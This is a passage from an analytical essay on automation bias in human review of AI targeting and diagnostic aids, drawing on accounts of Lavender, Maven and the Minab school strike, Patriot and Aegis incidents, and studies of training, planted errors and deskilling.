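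However, participants in the same experiment preferred and trusted the systems with simple explanations, which took less effort to use. An armed force that chose its software based on operators' preferences might therefore choose the less safe version. Answering first also has risks. In a study of medical diagnosis by Cabitza and colleagues, some doctors stuck to their first judgement when the AI disagreed, and when it agreed, they could trust it too much afterwards.

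Telling people how a system fails may work better than reminding them what is at stake. In a study of software for selecting job applicants, Kupfer and colleagues found that people checked recommendations more thoroughly if they knew the AI might make errors, and that thorough checking improved their decisions. Stressing their responsibility made no significant difference. This suggests that an operator would gain more from learning about sources of error, such as borrowed phones, than from reminders of the value of human life, although choosing job applicants is very different from choosing targets.

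### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The Washington Institute notes that Israel has used AI systems such as Gospel and Lavender to combine intelligence and recommend targets. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described Lavender as a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mostly to make sure the target was male, even though they knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

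The Israeli army disputed this account. It said that it didn't use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence from different sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because the officers were anonymous and the army hasn't published records of its reviews.

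If the officers' account is accurate, more time would have helped only if they had used it to check something other than whether the target was male. That check catches an error only when the program has marked a woman. It can't distinguish a fighter from a male teacher or policeman. An officer working at this speed could approve 180 targets in an hour, about 18 of them wrong, and the check would miss most of the errors.

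### The Maven system in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Maven combines intelligence from many sources on one map. Image-recognition programs find possible targets in satellite or drone pictures, and Maven shows each in a yellow box. It can also rank the available weapons for a strike, and users can order the strike from the same screen. Because Maven helps people choose an action as well as analyse information, it crosses the boundary at which Onnasch and colleagues found harm most likely.

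It is less clear how much Maven shaped particular decisions. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, citing senior officials, reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautions that public knowledge of its use in Iran is limited. The Pentagon and Palantir, which makes the software, declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how well it had performed.

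Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said in a video that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He also said that AI can shorten work from hours or days to seconds.

Staff can work faster without thinking less about each target. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the founding director of the Maven project, as saying that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and only 3 per cent analysing it. If a target took 100 minutes, software that did all the collecting could cut this to three minutes without shortening the analysis. But the armed forces could have used the time saved to analyse each target for longer instead of striking more targets.

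Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, says in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the time operators have to check intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. He also warns that small design flaws can have large effects when a machine combines so much of the intelligence. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes a similar risk, that armed forces will give up human consideration for speed as these tools become normal.

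### How many minutes per target?

Neither side has published review times for Iran, but simple arithmetic shows what a given staff could manage:

Minutes per target = (reviewers × minutes each works) ÷ targets

The table assumes that reviewers work 12 hours without a break, do nothing else, and divide the targets so that only one person reviews each. US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day. According to Al-Monitor, the rate settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

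| Reviewers | 1,000 targets a day | 500 targets a day | 300 targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 10 | 7.2 minutes | 14.4 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 20 | 14.4 minutes | 28.8 minutes | 48 minutes |

The figure of 20 reviewers comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. CSIS cites an assessment that a US Army corps using Maven, with about 20 people in its targeting team, matched the performance of a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Nobody has shown that a team of 20 approved the strikes on Iran. If two people had to check each target, each would have half as much time to spend on it.

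Staff can also prepare targets before a war, which gives them more time than the table suggests. In an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks for the war with Iran. Even if that person worked 12 hours every day, they had about five minutes per target. At the same working hours, the 2003 planners would have had more than 100 hours for each. Sankar was describing planning, which other people may have checked, and he has a commercial interest in making the software sound fast.

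Average review times also don't show how a team divides its time between targets. Suppose 20 reviewers have 1,000 targets and spend five minutes on each of 900 straightforward ones. That leaves 99 minutes for each of the other 100. A team can therefore review difficult cases carefully on a busy day, if it knows which cases are difficult.

### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in the town of Minab that US records listed as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that two American missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

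The US government says it doesn't target civilians, and President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States was to blame. O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation in late November, so the public account relies heavily on unnamed officials.

Evidence that the building was a school had been available for years. Walls separated it from the military base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image shows bright paint on the walls and playground markings. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a program not connected to the official targeting database. Others reviewed the building several more times without updating that database.

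Someone who relied on the record could see that there was a building, but could not understand that it was a school or foresee that it would be full of children on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. This knowledge was all anyone needed to object to the strike, without any unusual moral principle or difficult weighing of harms. The analyst had noticed the changes but had no part in approving the strike. The people who can stop an attack may therefore lack the knowledge they need to do so, even when others in their organisation have it.

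Haste made it less likely that the original error would be corrected, though it didn't cause the error. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the demand for an overwhelming first attack left less time to finalise targets. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a CNN report that analysts updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first, and left fixed sites such as the school largely unchecked. Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. On the table's assumptions, one person would have had 43 seconds for each of the first day's targets. The Los Angeles Times' sources were unsure whether a review by the team would have raised doubts about the school.

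The officials said some staff also expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why. If these staff took the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound, they made an omission error. Palantir told the newspaper that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Even if Palantir is right, staff who misunderstood what the software checked had a reason to be less careful than they should have been.

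Palantir has since added a feature that looks for such inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work says it has already found some. The feature could prevent another Minab, but it could also encourage operators to rely on it to catch errors it can't detect. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this kind of error. He wants armed forces to assess the effects of their strikes afterwards. Operators would learn from these assessments how often the system is wrong and in what circumstances, which they can't learn from the screen.

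Warnings work only if people act on them. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's targeting systems did flag some Iranian records as out of date, but that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them cited "expediency", according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. This account and the report that staff expected Maven to warn them could both be true, since different people may have been using different systems. Staff who wrongly relied on Maven needed to understand it better, but commanders who saw the warnings already knew enough to order another check.

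## What can training change?

Parasuraman and Manzey give the best-known reason to doubt that better training will help staff who misunderstand what their software checks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and that it affects teams as well as individuals. They trace the problem largely to attention, and knowing that a machine can fail doesn't give busy operators more attention to devote to checking it.

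This is a strong objection to the idea that training determines whether operators can overrule a machine, but training could still help. A course that halved the wrongful strikes operators approved would be well worth running, even though it would not have prevented automation bias.

Much also depends on what the training consists of. Instructors can tell operators that a machine makes mistakes, or have them practise on a version with planted errors. They can also teach operators to do the task itself better, such as reading aerial video, or have them rehearse refusing a recommendation. A single course may combine these methods, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

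### Warnings and instruction

Warning people that a machine can be wrong does little by itself. The participants in the drone experiments knew that the robot could be wrong and still deferred to it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who carry out ultrasound scans, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong advice from an AI system even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

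More specific instruction seems to work better. In an experiment Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000, participants who were taught about automation bias and the errors it causes made fewer commission errors, but no fewer omission errors. Perhaps a recommendation on the screen reminds people of the lesson, whereas nothing reminds them when the machine makes no recommendation. Working in pairs didn't reduce either kind of error.

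A later and harder test was a randomised trial with doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to phrase requests to them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for the trial in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

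In the trial, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each case, along with ordinary reference material. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Reviewers who didn't know which doctors had received the errors then scored everyone's reasoning.

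Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, while those given recommendations containing errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases without the errors and 76.1 per cent with them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, although this was optional.

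The average understates the damage because it includes three cases with sound recommendations. If the errors did no harm in those cases, scores fell by about 28 points in the other three. A 20-hour course evidently doesn't fully protect doctors from bad advice. But both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial that changed what doctors saw on the screen. The 72 doctors, again trained in AI, received recommendations for six cases from a newer version of ChatGPT, with errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in standard tests and a rating of its answer to each case, shown as a number and a traffic light. Each rating was an average from three other language models. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others,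 with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

Screen design can therefore add to whatever training achieves. But a red light is also machine advice, so the doctors may have done better by deferring to the second opinion instead of thinking more critically about the first. Like explanations, such ratings can't reveal a surrender that none of the programs checked for.

### Practising with planted errors

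In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing failures teaches people more than hearing about them. They recruited 24 engineering students to run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, and later excluded one for not following instructions. The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. In a later session, an automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds.

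All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, it worked perfectly during practice. For the others, it missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback to make sure they noticed. All the students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

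| Error by the student | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who had practised with missed faults made far fewer omission errors the first time the aid missed a fault. The groups had only about a dozen students each, so the difference was about six people, but that is too large to attribute easily to chance. By the second missed fault, the students who had only received a warning had nearly caught up, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. In a command post, that first failure could kill people, which is a good reason to stage it in training.

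The practice made no difference to commission errors. The students had learned that the aid might fail to raise an alarm, but not that its diagnoses might be wrong. Bahner and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers that had the opposite result. Students who met wrong diagnoses in practice became better at checking diagnoses, but didn't monitor the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function a machine performs.

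During the earlier faults, students who later rejected the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89 per cent of the readings needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, compared with 49 per cent for students who followed the wrong diagnosis. Yet about a fifth of those who followed it had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested the idea again with 88 engineering students and a newer version of the simulation. Students had to pass a test in diagnosing faults by hand before taking part. All were warned to cross-check the aid, and half also received a wrong diagnosis from it at the start of the session. After five or twenty correct diagnoses, the aid gave every student a wrong one.

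Of the 44 students who had not experienced a failure before, nine (20.4 per cent) followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5 per cent). This time practice did reduce commission errors, because the earlier failure was of the same kind as the one in the test. The number of correct diagnoses between the two failures had no significant effect, but even the longest sessions lasted about two hours, too short to show what effect years of reliable service would have.

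An early failure affected the students' checking for longer than it affected their trust. Their trust in the aid fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they went on checking 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 per cent among students who had not experienced a failure. An organisation that only asked its operators how much they trusted a machine could therefore miss the benefit of the training.

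Reichenbach and colleagues also asked students what they had seen just before they made their final decision. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked everything. Four had opened all the right displays but could not correctly recall what was on them. Three of those four reported a normal flow of nitrogen when it was much too low. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway and could not clearly explain why.

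An instruction to check would not have helped the four who looked but didn't notice, because they had already checked. An operator in the command post could likewise open the video expecting to see fighters and not notice the raised hands. A better exercise might require operators to describe what the men are doing before approving the strike.

These experiments planted only factual errors. An instructor could plant a moral error by having the targeting aid correctly identify four fighters and count the bystanders, but recommend a strike while the fighters have their hands up. The students were cautious only about the kind of failure they had met, so operators who have practised only with mistaken identities may not be ready for a moral error.

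### Experience in the task

Far fewer students followed the wrong diagnosis in the second experiment than in the first, even among those who had received only a warning. The entrance test may be one reason, because it excluded students who could not diagnose faults by themselves. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation is tentative, but studies of medical images support it.

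In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale that runs from harmless to highly suspicious. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

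| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but were still wrong more often than right. The difference between the two columns probably overstates the harm of bad advice, because good advice will have improved the ratings in the first. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that the inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings. The drone participants who gave way were less confident too.

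Smaller studies have found the same pattern. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which an AI system had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers judged the wrongly marked scans unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without the system and seven times with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong advice reduced accuracy by 9.6 per cent among radiography students and 4.3 per cent among qualified radiographers.

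Years of work involve much more than practice in reading images, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of training. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* comes slightly closer to doing so by comparing early-stage trainee radiologists with advanced trainees who had completed a dedicated placement in breast imaging. Misleading AI output nearly halved the early trainees' diagnostic accuracy in cases of cancer, while the advanced trainees' accuracy held steady. But the advanced trainees had also been radiologists for longer, and the early trainees struggled to classify cancers even with correct advice.

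In the largest of these studies, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Experience, specialisation and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how AI assistance affected them. This doesn't directly contradict the other findings, because the overall effect combines the effects of good and bad advice, and people who resist bad advice may also gain less from good advice. Still, an employer can't assume that its longest-serving staff will work best with a machine.

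Experience can also make people reject good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested examiners on images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16 per cent of cases, they disregarded a correct suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis. After a correct suggestion, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake, while experts were more likely to abandon a correct answer. Experience may therefore raise an operator's false-override rate as well as the hit rate.

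Even specialists can do worse when they reject a good system. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, AI assistance improved emergency specialists' results on subtle cases of collapsed lung by 42.6 points. The study also cites evidence that junior doctors gain the most from correct advice and lose the most from wrong advice.

Experience seems to give people an answer of their own to compare with the machine's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which doctors deferred more to an AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Experienced people may therefore lose part of their advantage if they always see the machine's recommendation first.

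Dratsch suggested in a press release from the RSNA, a society of radiologists, that hospitals teach users how a system reasons and make them feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment on software for choosing job applicants supports teaching more than accountability, since stressing responsibility made no significant difference there. Some medical schools have begun to combine instruction with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through an exercise with a chatbot.

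A radiologist's experience is relevant to the question on the screen, which is whether a patient may have cancer. Experience in reading aerial video is relevant to whether the men in the command post's video are fighters or have raised their hands. That experience is not relevant to how many bystanders are too many, which is a matter for ethics training.

### Rehearsing the refusal

People can detect an error and still not act on it, like the student who saw that the readings contradicted the aid. An operator who refuses a recommendation may also have to explain why to a commander, so it may help to have refused one before.

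There is little direct evidence on whether such rehearsal helps people overrule machines. Research on challenging colleagues is not very encouraging. In a study published in 2016, Daniel Raemer and colleagues randomly assigned practising anaesthetists to take a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. During the operation, other staff did things that the anaesthetist ought to have challenged. Those who had already taken the workshop didn't challenge these actions significantly more often than those who hadn't. A single workshop is a weak test of rehearsal, though, and challenging a surgeon to their face may be harder than rejecting a machine's recommendation.

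Armed forces rely heavily on drills, which can make a response almost automatic. This helps if the response is right, but a crew can also rehearse complying with the machine's recommendation.

### Patriot crews in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them automatically. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the Army prepared crews to use it. Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Critics said that training consisted of "rote drills" instead of practice in judgement. The system had also won a good reputation in the 1991 Gulf War. Crews became biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

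Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. In some of the incidents that year, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified aircraft.

Britain's board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot system had classified it as a missile designed to attack radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. The board found that they were fully trained, but that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

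A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that Patriot's way of operating, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to the 2003 war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in that war, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. If a system mistook only one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile, it would produce 41 false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so a crew trained to trust every alarm would usually be wrong to fire.

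John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had studied Patriot for decades, examined the incidents for the Army. He argued that the Army had automated too much of the work without considering what was left for the crew to do, and that people are bad at watching a machine for long periods and then intervening in seconds. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he maintained that effective supervision requires expertise, which takes much longer to develop than skill at routine drills. Kahn and colleagues quote the assessment that an inadequately trained staff makes a semi-automatic system fully automatic in practice.

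These inquiries support the ability claim, but they also show that the content of training matters. The crew that shot down the Tornado did much as their training had taught them, and a longer course of the same kind might have made them fire sooner. Better training would have included false alarms, as the spacecraft simulations did, so that crews practised holding fire as well as shooting.

### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

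The US Navy uses a similar system, Aegis, to defend its ships. Kahn and colleagues compare the two because both can identify targets and fire without further human action, but the Army and the Navy organised their crews differently.

| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual approach | Guidance made automatic engagement the default | Several trained sailors help to identify a target, even in an automatic mode |
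| Attitude taught to crews | Trust the system and react quickly | Equipment may fail, and the crew bears responsibility |
| Notable failure | Crews accepted wrong identifications in 2003 | A crew misread correct data in 1988 |

In the 1988 failure, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and showed a civilian aircraft climbing. Members of the crew reported a military aircraft descending as if to attack.

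The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of a possible attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who ran the Navy's inquiry, concluded that stress and fixation on the task may have led sailors to distort the data unconsciously. Once some of them believed a fighter was approaching, they interpreted new information to fit that belief.

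The crew had trained on Aegis and had correct information in front of them. They made a mistake similar to that of the students who opened the right displays but remembered a normal flow of nitrogen, except that the crew's expectation came from people instead of the machine. Teaching the crew to distrust Aegis more would not have saved the passengers. Having one sailor read the altitude aloud from the screen whenever another called the aircraft a threat might have helped.

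Distrust of a machine is also different from restraint. According to a Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues, the equipment used to request an aircraft's identity may be faulty, and crews should send aircraft to look at a contact that doesn't reply. But if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who followed this advice would distrust the equipment and still shoot.

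The manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it can't show exactly what the crew had learned. The two disasters show that crews can kill the wrong people either by trusting a mistaken machine or by misreading an accurate one, and training against the first error doesn't protect them from the second. But one disaster in each service is too little evidence to tell whether the Army's approach or the Navy's is safer.

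### Screeners who rejected wrong scores

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, offer a more hopeful example. They answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide which reports to investigate. Since 2016, a program has used public records to score each report from 1 to 20 on the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years.

For a time, a technical fault caused the program to show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later calculated what those scores should have been and compared the workers' decisions with both sets of scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they report that workers were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override the program.

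The workers may not have realised there was a fault. They could hear the caller's account and look at records themselves, so a wrong score would often have conflicted with what they already knew. They also had more time than a Patriot crew and could compare the score with their long experience of the work. Their success is good evidence that expertise and access to independent information help, but not that training in how to use the program does.

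Anna Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed workers for a study published in 2022, and found that they had received little information about how the program worked. Some tried to work out for themselves what made a score go up or down. The workers relied on details of each case that the program didn't consider, and on their sense of its limitations. Training on the program might also have helped them, but they were able to do a good deal without it.

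The program predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, but many of the same workers cared more about whether the child was in danger now. A worker could accept the prediction and still think it a poor reason to investigate a family. That kind of disagreement is closer to a moral override than anything the radiologists did.

In another study from 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues analysed about four years of decisions. They calculated that if the county had followed the program alone, the rate at which it investigated reports about Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than the rate for white children. Under the workers' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. The workers' effect on accuracy was less clear, and it depends on whether removal from home is the right outcome to predict.

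## Does the skill survive long reliance on the machine?

The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could compare a score with what they had learned from years of taking calls. New workers who see a score on every call may learn less from the calls, and experienced workers may forget some of what they knew. Losing an ability by leaving the work to a machine is called deskilling. Operators who can no longer recognise a bad recommendation still have the right to refuse it, but they can't use that right well.

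### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) describes how this could happen in industrial plants, where people watch automatic controls and take over if something goes wrong. Engineers give the computer the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Most of the automated tasks are routine work that used to keep the operator in practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge notes that physical skills like this fade without use. Knowledge fades too, and she asks readers to think of a school subject they once passed an exam in and have not thought about since.

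The operator has to take over when the process is already going wrong, which requires unusual actions and more skill than normal running. By then, "a formerly experienced operator" may have become an inexperienced one. The operator may also know little about what the process has been doing. People who run plants by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must take over from a machine within seconds doesn't have time to do that.

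Bainbridge also reports a worry that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which later generations would not have. She knew of one plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

Only part of this argument applies to the command post. Refusing a strike takes no dexterity, so it hardly matters if manual skills fade. But the operator needs to read aerial video, remember how the program tends to fail and know what normal activity on the road looks like, and these abilities also depend on practice.

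### Why a better machine can be harder to overrule

Suppose an operator handles 100 recommendations a shift. If the program is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the operator has about five chances a shift to catch an error. If it is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, the operator has about one chance every ten shifts. The more accurate program gives the operator less practice at catching errors and less reason to expect one. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

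A more reliable machine can therefore lower the operator's hit rate. This doesn't always make the operator and machine together less safe, as the invented figures in this table show.

| Machine's error rate | Operator's hit rate | Wrong recommendations accepted per 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 40 |
| 3% | 20% | 48 |
| 1% | 0% | 20 |

A modest improvement in the machine can do more harm than good if it makes the operator much less careful, but a large improvement can reduce the number of errors that get accepted even if the operator stops catching any.

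A machine can improve at one task but not another. A new version of a targeting aid might identify fighters more accurately but still ignore signs of surrender. An operator impressed by its record might stop watching the video and so miss people raising their hands, even though they surrender as often as before.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to intervene. She warns against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Her warning applies to machines in everyday use, not to errors planted during training, which made students more careful in the spacecraft simulations.

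### Pilots and manual flying

Airline pilots have relied on automation for decades, so they are a good test of whether unused skills fade. In a 2016 study, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The comparison can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of flying less often, but it supports Bainbridge's claim that even experienced people need to keep practising.

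Stephen Casner and colleagues found a different pattern in 2014, when they tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to control the aircraft and read its instruments, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising when an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

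This second finding matters more to an operator who reviews recommendations, because recognising a failed instrument is much like recognising a bad recommendation. It also suggests that paying attention while the machine works may preserve some skills. But the sample was small, and pilots whose minds wander may already have been weaker at these tasks.

People can also struggle to resume a task after relying on a machine for much less time. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports an experiment in which 56 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system by hand or with one of three aids. Only students whose aid had carried out the repairs as well as recommending them had trouble returning to manual work. In an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, people with the most automated aid instead coped better after it failed, apparently because they had spent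 more time checking its diagnoses. What people do while the machine is working may therefore matter as much as the amount of work it does for them.

### Doctors who found fewer growths without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and clinics judge doctors partly by the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

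*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the video during examinations. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with ones from the three months before the system arrived. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic after its introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

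| Period and method | Examinations | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had almost 28 years' experience on average. Even with the AI, they did no better than they had alone before they started using it.

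The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, mainly because Poland had suspended its national screening programme, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, suggests the doctors may have paid less attention to each examination. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, a gap that Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers important. Zhou also finds it unclear whether the patients who had an unaided examination after the AI arrived were chosen at random. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

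The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. More of the later patients were men, in whom doctors find adenomas more often, so the rate should have risen. But the fall was largest at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to drop back by chance. The doctors also did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, or fewer cancers.

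If the AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely reason. The doctors still did almost half of their examinations without it, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on the system made doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without it. That would be a lapse of effort, which a doctor might correct much faster than they could regain a lost skill.

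A trial in Norway is consistent with this. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start.

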